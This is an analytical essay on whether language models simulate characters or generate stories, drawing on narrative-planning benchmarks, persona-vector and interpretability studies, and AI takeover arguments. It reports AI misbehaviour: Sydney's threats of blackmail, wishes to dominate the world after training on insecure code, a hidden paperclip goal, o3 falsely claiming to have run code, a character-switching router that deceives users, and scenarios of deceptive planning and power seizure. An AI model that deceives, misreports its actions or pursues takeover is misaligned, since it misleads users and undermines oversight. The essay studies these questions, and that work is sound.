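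Universe did track its characters' traits, and Stephano could play his part only because the program rated him as unpleasant enough. Within the limits set by those traits, the program chose events to meet the author's goals. By 1987 it had about 65 plot fragments. Lebowitz (1987) judged in *Planning Stories* that characters who followed only their own goals would behave believably but probably not interestingly.

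An author's goals can also produce nonsense if nothing constrains them. *The Tomato Festival* (Dueifi and Eger, 2024) gives the example of a bank heist story that the author wants to end with the robber having the money. A planning program looks for an efficient way to reach that ending, and in the most efficient plan, the bank teller delivers the money to the robber's house. Every step is possible and the story ends as the author wanted, but no teller would do this.

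*Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) gives a similar example with a king, a knight and a princess. The story must end with the king dead and the princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. Riedl and Young's program also looks for a goal that explains each character's actions, and a reason for the character to adopt it. In a better version of the story, the princess loves the knight and refuses the king's proposal, the king locks her up, and the knight kills him.

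So one program can model both an author and its characters. *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) calls these two parts the author model and the character model, and sorts earlier systems by how much of each they have. The game *Dwarf Fortress* has little or no author model, while Dehn's program had little or no character model. A language model could also contain some of both, in proportions that vary with the text.

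Unlike Universe, whose code contains goals such as "churn" that anyone could read, a language model has no list of goals written into it. It also needn't have an author's goals. Dehn compared those goals to scaffolding, which is gone from the finished story but has shaped every scene. A model that learned from finished stories might reproduce the effects of an author's goals without having those goals itself.

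### Four hard cases

An author can write a genius character without being a genius. She can choose the answer first and build the problem around it, spend a month on a remark the character makes in a second, and have the other characters react with awe. A model could imitate these techniques on either view, but the views lead to different predictions when someone else sets the problem. If the model generates stories, describing the character as the greatest mind of the century should change the character's portrayal and how others react, but do little to improve the solution. If the model simulates the character, the solution should improve as the character is described as more intelligent, up to the limit of the model's ability.

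The model could be simulating the novelist, in which case its output might be identical to a story generator's. Anyone who says that a model simulates people therefore has to say which person, because only a simulation of the engineer would be much use to the client.

Suppose a detective notices clay on the gardener's boots and concludes that he crossed the field where the murder took place. The village has 400 people, and the murderer certainly has clay on his boots, but so does one in 20 of the innocent. That is about 20 innocent people, so the gardener's chance of being the murderer is 1 in 21, or about 5%. In a novel, the detective is far more likely to be right, because the author decided who did it before she put the clay there. If such deductions turn out right in nine novels out of ten, a model that predicts novels well should make the detective right about nine times in ten.

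A simulation of a working detective would treat the clay as a reason to look at 21 people. Changing the clue should show the difference. If we add that every road in the village is covered in the same clay, the simulated detective should lose interest in the boots, but a story generator may still have him name the gardener, who breaks down and confesses.

A story generator writing a chess game into a novel should put a queen sacrifice where the tension peaks and have the opponent turn pale. It matters much less whether the sacrifice wins, or is even legal, since few readers will check the moves. A simulation of the two players has to keep track of the position and choose moves that suit each player's strength, including mistakes if one is a beginner.

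But records of real chess games are texts too, and almost every move in them is legal, so a model has to produce legal moves to continue them in the usual way. The story-generator view therefore predicts that the same model will play better chess when continuing a bare list of moves than when continuing a novel. If the model simulates the players, the surrounding prose should make little difference.

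A valid proof is still valid when a character in a story gives it, whereas a pump in a story moves no water. For proofs, the views differ over what happens when a familiar pattern stops working.

The usual proof that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction starts by supposing that it equals a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even as well. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms.

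Suppose the teacher in the dialogue tries to prove in the same way that the square root of 4 is irrational. The pattern gives a² = 4b², so 4 divides a², and therefore 4 divides a, which leads to the same contradiction. The mistake is in "therefore 4 divides a", since 4 divides 2² but doesn't divide 2. A story generator might continue to the end, with the pupil exclaiming at the right moments, whereas a simulated mathematician would stop and say that the square root of 4 is 2. Few models would make this mistake, because the training text states the square root of 4 so often, but the same kind of change works on theorems that hardly anyone has written about.

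### Would it work outside the story?

The reader's proposal of "Spock in a world where the film is real" works as a reply to all of these cases. The detective is a good simulation of a detective in a world where clay on the boots means guilt. The engineer lives in a world where dripping taps bring on insight and the repair then holds. For any story, one can describe a world in which it really happened. The reader accepted this, and concluded that "simulator" and "next-token predictor" are both aids to thought that people should spell out when they get to a serious question.

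The reply works as a description of finished texts. But if the defender can choose the world after reading the text, no output could count against the simulation view. To predict anything, the defender has to choose the world beforehand. For most purposes, the world that matters is ours, where the client has a real pump.

The remaining distinction is whether the steps would work outside the story. To find out, someone has to carry them out where no author has arranged the result, and check whether they produce the result the text describes. Chess moves can be tested on a board, and a proof can be checked by a careful reader or a program. Testing the detective's method takes real cases with known culprits, and testing the engineer's repair takes a pump, or at least a good computer model of one. If the text says only that the engineer "found the fault", it contains no steps to test, and it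 fails as engineering however well it reads.

Asking readers whether a plan would work is no substitute for trying its steps. Riedl and Young define a believable character by how the audience perceives her, which is the right standard for fiction. Lebowitz noticed that a story plan doesn't have to be perfect, because people accept odd combinations of events and supply the missing motives themselves. Readers will do the same for a language model's plan, and may conclude that it would work.

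A model's success doesn't always count against the story-generator view either. Typical steps often work, since many of the texts a model learned from describe things people really did. For example, reading the test logs first is both common advice and good advice. Only a problem that the usual steps don't solve can show whether a model can work out a repair or just knows how repairs go in texts.

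Even then, the result measures whether the steps work, not whether that person would take them. Suppose a pupil in the dialogue is confused for ten pages and then produces a flawless proof. The proof works outside the story, but it fails as a simulation of that pupil. The model may have solved the problem with its own abilities and attributed the answer to the pupil. A good simulation of a poor engineer should produce a repair that fails because of the mistakes she in particular would make.

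The story-generator view also predicts where a model's steps will work and where they won't. Failed steps are hard to hide in a published proof or program, so most proofs and programs in the training text are sound, and a model that continues them in the usual way tends to produce steps that work. A novelist can make a heist succeed by deciding what the guards, the alarm and the teller do, and the same is true of stories in which an AI takes over the world. A model that continues such a story may produce a plan that has worked only in fiction, where the author controls the outcome.

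## What experiments show about characters and planning inside models

Researchers can't tell how a model arrived at a text just by reading it, so they also look at activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. Sometimes they find a pattern that goes with one idea, such as rabbits or flattery, and they can strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model is writing. If the text changes to match, the pattern was helping to produce it.

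### A rhyme chosen in advance

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Inside the model, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme.

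After the interference, the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. If the model had looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, only that word would have changed. So a model that outputs one token at a time can still select a word several tokens ahead and write towards it. The model had at least narrowed the ending down to a few candidates in advance, whereas a chatbot playing 20 questions seems not to choose an object before the questions begin.

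Authors choose the ending first, as in Dehn's example of Lando, so the rhyme study fits the story-generator view at least as well as the simulation view. In the engineer's case, evidence of simulation would be a pattern inside the model that represents the fault she suspects and is active before she names it. Changing a number in the test logs should change the pattern and, with it, her next step.

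Anthropic traced the model's steps in a simplified copy of the model, and reported that this gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Plots that work and characters with reasons

Another way to separate the two views is to give a model a story problem in which the events must be possible and the characters must have reasons for what they do. Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, did this with three problems from research on story programs. They described the characters, possible actions and required ending in ordinary English, and checked each plan with a logic program.

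In the first problem, a secret agent has to collect a gun and a key, get past the guards and kill a mastermind. The plan only has to be possible, and the shortest takes seven steps.

The second problem comes from Riedl and Young's work. King Jafar must end up married to Jasmine, and the genie of a magic lamp must end up dead. The genie can cast love spells, but a dragon has the lamp, and only Aladdin can kill the dragon. Jafar can give Aladdin orders. Every deliberate action must serve a goal that an earlier event gave the character, so Aladdin can't fetch the lamp just to advance the plot. The shortest plan takes 12 steps.

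The third is a western in which a parent wants a shop's medicine for a child with a snakebite. The plan must contain a conflict, where one character's action would spoil another's plan. It can include actions that a character intends but never carries out.

Each model attempted each problem 30 times. Reinforcement learning had trained the last three models listed here to reason at length.

| Model | Secret agent | Aladdin | Western |
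|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |

The models clearly produced possible plots more easily than motivated characters. Training in reasoning seems to have helped, but o1-mini, which had that training, never solved the Aladdin problem. Thirty attempts is also a small number, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 30 about 4% of the time.

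The Aladdin problem needs a longer plan, but length alone doesn't explain the gap. o1 did much better on a problem where the secret agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid than on a similarly sized version of the Aladdin story with one go-between added. In most of its failed Aladdin plans, the events could have happened in the order given. In a typical one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it seems to threaten him, then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no reason that the plan establishes. o1 often invented motives, although the instructions told it not to, but it rarely invented paths that weren't on the secret agent's map.

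A story generator would probably fail in this way, because it would bring the plot to its ending and give the characters the usual motives for such a plot. A simulated Aladdin would leave the lamp alone until Jafar sent him for it. Wang and Kreminski suspect that the training text is the cause, because stories show what characters do but often leave their intentions unstated or deliberately unclear.

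The test puts the simulation view at a disadvantage, though. Killing a dragon that seems threatening is a human thing to do, and it failed only because the rules barred motives from outside the plan. The models also had to plan for every character at once towards a fixed ending, as an author would. Asking a model what Aladdin would do next, without telling it how the story ends, would test simulation more directly.

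o1 sometimes solved the western in ways that no storyteller would choose. In one plan, the parent takes the medicine away from the child in order to heal the child, which conflicts with the child's intention to keep it for the same purpose. In larger versions with more characters, some of them only thought about taking the medicine. That saved them the walk to the shop, because the rules didn't require an unexecuted action to be possible. These plans satisfied the definition of a conflict but made little sense as stories.

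The models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do. A conventional planning program called Glaive solves the original Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds, while o1 took about 100 seconds per attempt and failed more than half the time. A program can easily track which characters have a reason to do what if it has a place to record this.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Based Character Simulation for Story Writing*, built a system in which GPT-4o played each character separately. Each character had a goal, a physical state and a memory. GPT-4o also played a director, who chose the next character to act and told that character what to do. The characters acted out the scenes in chronological order, and GPT-4o then rewrote the results as a story, with the events in the order a reader would meet them.

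The researchers compared this role-play method with two systems that write directly from a plan, Agents' Room and Dramatron, using 28 writing prompts. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged each pair of stories twice, swapping their order the second time. It chose the role-played story in 41 of 56 comparisons with Agents' Room and 47 of 56 with Dramatron. The margin over Agents' Room was smallest for creativity, at 36 to 20.

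Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to simulating the characters, but their own example suggests a simpler explanation. In one story, a courier called Aerie meets a scholar and later recalls an earlier journey to a remote site. Dramatron wrote the meeting before the journey, so it had to make up what Aerie says about the site. In the role-play system, Aerie had already made the journey and remembered it. Keeping track of earlier events would produce that advantage even if Aerie spoke only stock lines. The experiment didn't test role-play separately from scene order, and no human readers judged the stories.

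The characters also had little freedom, because the director kept them to a plot that another model had extracted from an existing human story. The director sometimes rejected a character's response and repeated the same command, mostly near the end of a scene, so the researchers limited the exchanges to ten rounds.

### Traits and characters as directions

Chatbots sometimes change character abruptly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became "Sydney" in 2023, declared love for users and threatened blackmail. The paper looks for patterns of activations that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up.

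To find such a pattern, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and record its average activations as it answers. They then do the same with prompts for the opposite behaviour and subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result is a list of numbers that acts as a direction. Adding it to the model's activations while it writes makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker. Marks and colleagues point out that a prompt, examples of the trait or further training can each move a model along the same direction. The direction for evil can be broken down into finer ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These are active when the model reads training texts that contain those things.

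*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to audit models whose weights are public, because prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviours a model suppresses or resists.

Lu and colleagues extended the approach from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They worked with three open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. According to Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* page, they recorded activations for 275 kinds of character, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. The helpful AI assistant lies at one end of a direction in these activations, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the other end, it seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI.

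The base versions of these models, which have not been trained to be assistants, already have the same direction. In them, it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant. This suggests that post-training did not build the Assistant from nothing. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that the Assistant is a mixture of many character types.

Some conversations, especially emotional ones, moved the models' activations away from the Assistant's end, and the models behaved less like an assistant. Limiting how far the activations could move prevented some harmful answers.

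These results are good evidence that models represent characters internally and that these representations affect what the models write. They are much weaker evidence about whether the characters are simulated people, because a story generator would also need to represent a jester to choose his jokes. A model's representation of a ghost has to come from stories, since there are no observations of how real ghosts behave.

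Most of the traits also concern manner or morals, whereas a simulation of the engineer would need to represent what she knows and how well she reasons. Researchers could test for this by pushing a model towards an expert engineer and checking whether it diagnoses a faulty pump better, then pushing it towards a beginner and checking whether it makes a beginner's mistakes.

### How one habit changes the whole character

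Marks and colleagues propose predicting the effect of a training example, a request paired with a response, by asking what sort of character would give that response to that request. According to their persona selection model, training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too.

This would explain a surprising result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model's answers in conversations unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

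Suppose the model starts out treating the Assistant as 99% likely to be a well-meaning programmer and 1% likely to be a malicious one. A well-meaning programmer inserts a security hole unasked one time in 100, and a malicious one does so every other time. After one example with a hole in it, the probability that the programmer is malicious becomes:

0.01 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

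After a second example, the probability is about 0.96. If the request had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the model could not have inferred from the example which one it was playing. Researchers have found that when they add an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, the model learns to write the code without becoming malicious elsewhere. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

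The calculation treats training as evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this idea, in which the trained model is still a pure predictor, is somewhat too strong. But researchers have found some evidence for the idea inside a model. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind, and they could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting the pattern. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

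It isn't obvious that those characters behave like real people. Most programmers who write insecure code are careless or in a hurry, and very few want to take over the world. Moving from minor wrongdoing to world domination is much more common in fiction. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a well-known example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. Because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, the answer shows only that a stock plot was a plausible continuation for the model.

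Some of the Assistant's mistakes also suggest storytelling rather than simulation. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied a number from the screen. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A simulation that worked out what an AI assistant can do wouldn't include a blazer, but the detail fits a person offering to meet a customer. A defender of simulation could reply that the model was simulating a human shopkeeper. That may be true, but then the model was no longer simulating the character who was supposed to be speaking.

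Other mistakes don't resemble any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two beliefs about the Assistant, that it answers "no" to trick questions and that it knows arithmetic. They compare the result to an actor following contradictory stage directions.

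They also discuss a character in a story who says water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want him to be wrong or may not know the right answer. They count neither case against their account, because the author is still trying to portray the character. Only text that serves some other purpose, such as a coded message to the reader, would count. This standard is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any strange output can be explained as a failed attempt to portray a character. The account is easier to test where it predicts a change in advance, as it does for the insecure code.

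### The Assistant outside its own lines

If a model plays the Assistant only when it writes the Assistant's lines, the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the rest of the text. Marks and colleagues tested this by having a model continue a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads meant a harmless question about dice and tails meant a request to help with mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, so the model had to supply it.

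Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, which varied the tasks and switched which side of the coin led to which task, it gave a much higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side a probability of around 50%.

A simulation of the user and the coin would leave the odds even, as the base model did. A story generator might favour heads if it had learned that such stories turn out well, but then the base model should have done the same. So post-training changed what the model wrote as someone other than the Assistant. The model itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may instead have learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the model writes. All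 three explanations fit the result. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the term "persona dominance" for the possibility that the Assistant comes to infuse the whole model.

Post-training usually has less effect outside conversations. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a chat, it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook file and, as a base model might, completed the file instead of writing a poem.

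The choice of character can also serve an aim that no character has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that switches characters a router.

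A plot can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues consider a model that simulates an entire story around the Assistant, perhaps one like the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose hero becomes corrupt. In the early chapters, the Assistant would be sincerely helpful and wouldn't be planning anything. Someone who examined only its beliefs and aims would miss the danger, which would come from the kind of story the model was generating. This applies the story-generator view to the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues leave open how often, if ever, it happens.

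### Qwen3 playing Qwen3

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found only a weak overall tendency for the model to make Qwen3's supposed mistakes, but individual cases varied more than this suggests.

The clearest effect concerned lipoic acid, a compound that one of the cell's enzymes needs. The training documents stated that Qwen3 wrongly thinks the enzyme can do without it, but none showed Qwen3 making the mistake. When the researchers told the model that it was Qwen3, it sometimes made the mistake, and in one answer it cited "recent research" on an alternative mechanism that it had invented. When they told it that it was Claude, it correctly explained why the enzyme needs the acid. The researchers chose these two answers to show the contrast at its strongest.

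In either role, the model could report that Qwen models get this wrong. So it had both the correct fact and a description of the character's error, and the name in the instructions affected which it used. Simulating a mistaken expert requires this. But the invented research also looks like a typical defence of a wrong answer, which a model could produce without working out how someone who held the belief would reason about enzymes.

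The results differed for other beliefs. The model hardly adopted a harmless error about haemoglobin. When the documents stated that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model made that mistake as often in the role of Claude as in the role of Qwen3. This misconception is common and must already have been in the model's training data, so the documents may simply have made it more likely in any role.

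The effect also depended on how the model learned about the error. When the researchers put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model agreed that Qwen3 held the false belief but still gave the correct answer itself. Written reasoning slowed the effect: the error appeared within 500 training steps without it, but took more than 3,000 to reach the same level with it.

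The researchers suggested that the model's reluctance to repeat dangerous errors might point to something like an actor with values of its own. A reader offered a simpler explanation in the comments on *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*. One part of the model might predict what the character would say, while another suppresses false or harmful statements because training has penalized them so often. The reader recommended testing topics that developers have no reason to suppress, such as a favourite colour. In a similar extra test, the researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen often uses the name "Thorne", and it used the name more when told it was Qwen.

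The researchers also considered whether the model might be predicting a character who knows everything the model knows. This would fit the results, but such a character is a poor simulation of any particular person and would be no use for predicting what an inexperienced engineer would overlook.

### Characters after reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns a model's conversational style, its preferences and which of the facts it has learned it will state. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model could get better at producing them without any change in the character it plays. People disagree about whether its goals would still be the character's goals.

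Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character behind it. AlphaZero, for example, started from random weights and had no people to imitate. But a language model has already learned to predict many people who pursue goals before reinforcement learning begins, and adapting that ability should be easier than building another from nothing. The training tasks also still consist mostly of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give the rewarded answer.

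How much a model learns after its next-token training is poorly understood. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. They didn't notice their account becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they call this an intuition. They expect the account to be less reliable for a model that reads industrial sensors or runs hundreds of factories at once, since no character in the training text has done that.

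The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is far more pessimistic about superintelligence, but his view of present models is closer to theirs than the title suggests. He thinks an AI has only two practical ways to find the actions needed to invent new sciences or run companies for years. One is to imitate what skilled people do. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is to have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He attributes the abilities of current language models almost entirely to imitation, and he thinks this is why they aren't ruthless.

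Byrnes doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence. He expects developers to reach it with some other kind of AI or, less likely, by changing language models so that they draw fully on the second method. Either way, the system's behaviour would no longer come from imitating people. One reader objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, so the papers Byrnes cites to show that its role is small may soon be out of date. The reader also argued that a system that begins by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learns to pursue them more effectively. Neither offered an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

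Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current models and looks at what written reasoning adds to it. In the simplest form of such reasoning, a model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes a different one, and after a few rounds picks the best. This procedure is independent of any character, which can only influence which answers come up and which one the model selects. For example, if a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, a friendly character won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and it would reject the idea if it did come up.

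Reinforcement learning should improve both the proposing and the selecting, and Bostock thinks the reasoning might come to resemble a systematic search through possible moves. The character would then have to judge options that nobody in the training text has faced. Bostock doesn't expect it to judge them like a person who had grown up to that level of ability, because training on repeated programming and mathematics problems is nothing like how people develop their values. A commenter replied that the traits developers strengthen throughout training would probably persist, with no sudden break when the model became superintelligent.

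Bostock's account is an untested sketch, but it leads to a prediction about the engineer. If the model arrives at a repair mostly by search, describing her as brilliant or mediocre should affect her manner and the first repairs she thinks of, while the quality of the final repair should depend increasingly on how well the model can check its own proposals. The result would be neither a typical story nor a faithful simulation of her. o1's plan for the western may be an early example, since taking the medicine from the child met the formal definition of a conflict, but it's hard to imagine a parent doing it.

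## Why a model that simulates planners would be more dangerous

So far the engineer has wanted to save her project. Suppose instead that she knows the pump will fail within a month, and she wants the client to pay before then. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

A story generator would write familiar scenes in which the engineer flatters the client and shreds a report late at night. A junior colleague with a conscience would probably find her out, because stories about such people tend to end that way. A model that simulated the engineer would have her ask which tests the client will run before paying, how long the pump can hold the test pressure, and who else has seen the logs. If the client then sent an inspector she hadn't expected, the story generator might have her charm him, while the simulated engineer would find out what he measures and change her plan.

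The argument that simulation is more dangerous depends on what happens when the inspector turns up. It has four premises:

1. Plans in stories exist to be read, and many of them would fail outside the story.
2. A model that simulates a planner chooses each step because, as far as that person can tell, it would work.
3. The people a model can simulate include liars, ambitious people, and ordinary people who behave badly under pressure.
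4. The model's output reaches software that carries it out or people who act on it.

If these are all true, a model that simulates planners can carry a harmful aim past obstacles, and a story generator mostly can't.

A planner that can recover from failures can often complete a long plan even if the individual steps are unreliable. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has an independent 70% chance of working. The whole plan then works about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If the planner notices each failure and gets one more independent try, each step works with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the plan works about 39% of the time. With a third try at each step, it works about 76% of the time. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the planner is free to try again after a failed step, which may not be true if, for example, someone calls the police.

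This also points to a weakness in the argument. When a model uses a tool, the tool's error messages become part of the text the model continues. After an error message, a programmer's log usually shows an attempt to fix the error. A story generator could therefore recover from many failures just by continuing the text in the usual way, which may be all Claude did when it repaired Piper's video game.

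### Plans that only have to work in a story

janus agreed that models often start writing about taking over the world when a prompt so much as hints at advanced AI, and posted an example. It takes the form of a last blog post by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The narrator asks an AI whether he should be afraid of it, and it answers "yes, definitely". It expects to merge with Google and become the smartest thing that ever lived. When he asks whether it will kill him, it tells him not to worry, because everyone becomes part of it. The piece is eerie and quite well told, but it contains no step that anyone could carry out.

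janus's answer to the first premise is that most stories aren't meant as realistic plans, but one of them could be, and that is enough for a story about taking over the world to lead, in principle, to a real takeover. How likely this is depends on how hard the world is to take over, how capable simulators become before something else takes it over, and what else developers have trained the model to do. janus thought that models with only next-token training were rather unlikely to manage it on their own. One reason was that they are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. A capable enough model could correct for this as it went along, and could keep notes outside the limited amount of text it can read at once.

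janus is right that nothing about stories rules out a workable plan. But a rare good plan is little use until something picks it out from the bad ones. If one takeover story in 10,000 contained a plan that would work, a model that acted on a single story would almost certainly fail. It would do much better if it could test the steps first, or if reinforcement learning had already rewarded steps that passed a test. The first premise is therefore most secure for plans that nobody can rehearse, such as deceiving a government for years. It is least secure for breaking into computers, because people have published many accounts of break-ins that worked, and a command usually succeeds or fails at once.

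In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to write useful research, but worried that it would write fiction that merely looked like research. They prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). The model wrote that there is no single solution, as a paper with that title probably would. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group that works on the problem. This time the model announced a full solution and described what the report would discuss.

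Under the new title, the model wrote a different promise but still didn't provide the solution. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the model could have done better. They don't expect fiction to remain a serious problem, because a prompt can include more evidence that a document is real, such as its date, web address and reports about it from reliable sources.

They also give a reason to accept the second premise, at least for very capable models. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts a person well has to model some of the world around that person, with nearby things in more detail than distant ones. To predict what the engineer will do about the inspector, the model must also predict the inspector and the pump. This is an argument about what good prediction requires. Researchers who look inside models have so far found rhymes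 chosen in advance and directions for character traits, which are much simpler than a plan to deceive a client.

An imperfect simulation can still be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a person who tries as hard as possible to do what a malevolent superintelligence would do. Trusting this person's advice would be foolish even though the person is only human, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival. They argue that a model with human-level ability would be dangerous for the same reason if it tried to predict a malevolent superintelligence.

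### Which planners might appear

In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about janus's essay, Scott Alexander asked whether there would be anything to worry about if future superintelligences looked like GPT. He was sure that GPT itself was not an agent. Someone paid to predict the next words of a passage quoting a manuscript held in Oxford might ring the librarian and ask what the manuscript says. GPT never plans to do this, although it could probably explain how, and Alexander didn't expect better versions to plan this way either.

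He offered three answers to his question. One was that it doesn't matter, because future superintelligences will be too different from GPT. Another was that a pure simulator is harmless, but post-training can make it simulate an agent all the time, and that agent can have bad aims. A superintelligence trained to simulate Darth Vader would probably do harm. Less obviously, one trained to simulate a helpful character might seize power so that it could do more good, even for people who don't want its help.

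Alexander also argued that agents might appear even if nobody asks for one. Suppose a user asks for the best way to obtain paperclips. If the model takes "best" literally, it may have to simulate a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is more paperclips. The maximizer could then reply that the best way is to run certain code, which would turn the real AI into a paperclip maximizer. Alexander said that a very dumb user might run it.

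This last answer is weaker than it looks, at least for a base model. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting what people write, and people who write about the best way to get paperclips mostly recommend a shop. Nothing in that training makes the model take "best" literally. Reinforcement learning could, if the score were the number of paperclips obtained, but then the danger would come from the score, and the model wouldn't need to simulate anybody. The answer about post-training has held up better, because developers now routinely train models to act as agents and let them run code without asking a user each time.

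Hubinger and colleagues had a different worry, that a model might predict AI planners rather than human ones. As AI systems improve, excellent work is more likely to have come from an AI. In their example, an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 probably came from outstanding human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine.

The same reasoning applies to a prompt that asks for brilliant research. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the papers in some field, and the prompt describes a paper so good that only one human paper in 10,000 would match it, compared with one AI paper in 100. The probability that an AI wrote the paper is then:

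0.01 × 0.01 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50

If only one human paper in a million would match the description, the probability rises to 99%. So the more a user demands, the less likely the model is to predict a human researcher.

If the model also expects that powerful AI systems may be malevolent, it may predict the work of one that wants to deceive its readers. Hubinger and colleagues think this could happen even if the training text contains no such system, because a good predictor should assign some probability to one existing. They noticed an early sign of the problem in another version of GPT-3.5, which wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it with the statement that an AI writer had written it. They caution that post-training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

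They proposed writing prompts that imply humans did the work without AI. They thought careful prompting of predictive models was the safest known way to get work of human or slightly superhuman quality from an AI, and they didn't regard prediction as unusually dangerous. But they recognized a circularity. Predicting the future is fairly safe if malevolent AI systems are unlikely ever to exist, but if such systems are likely, a model that predicts the future may bring their plans into the present.

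A story generator could also produce a malevolent AI, perhaps more readily, because fiction has so many of them. It would give the character a motive and frightening dialogue. The danger that worries Hubinger and colleagues arises only if a model tries to work out what such an AI would actually write to fool its readers.

### Whether texts about bad AI make models behave badly

Much of the writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and every large model learns from some of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this affects a model's behaviour by training models from scratch on different selections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the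 ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before post-training.

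| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51 | 40 |
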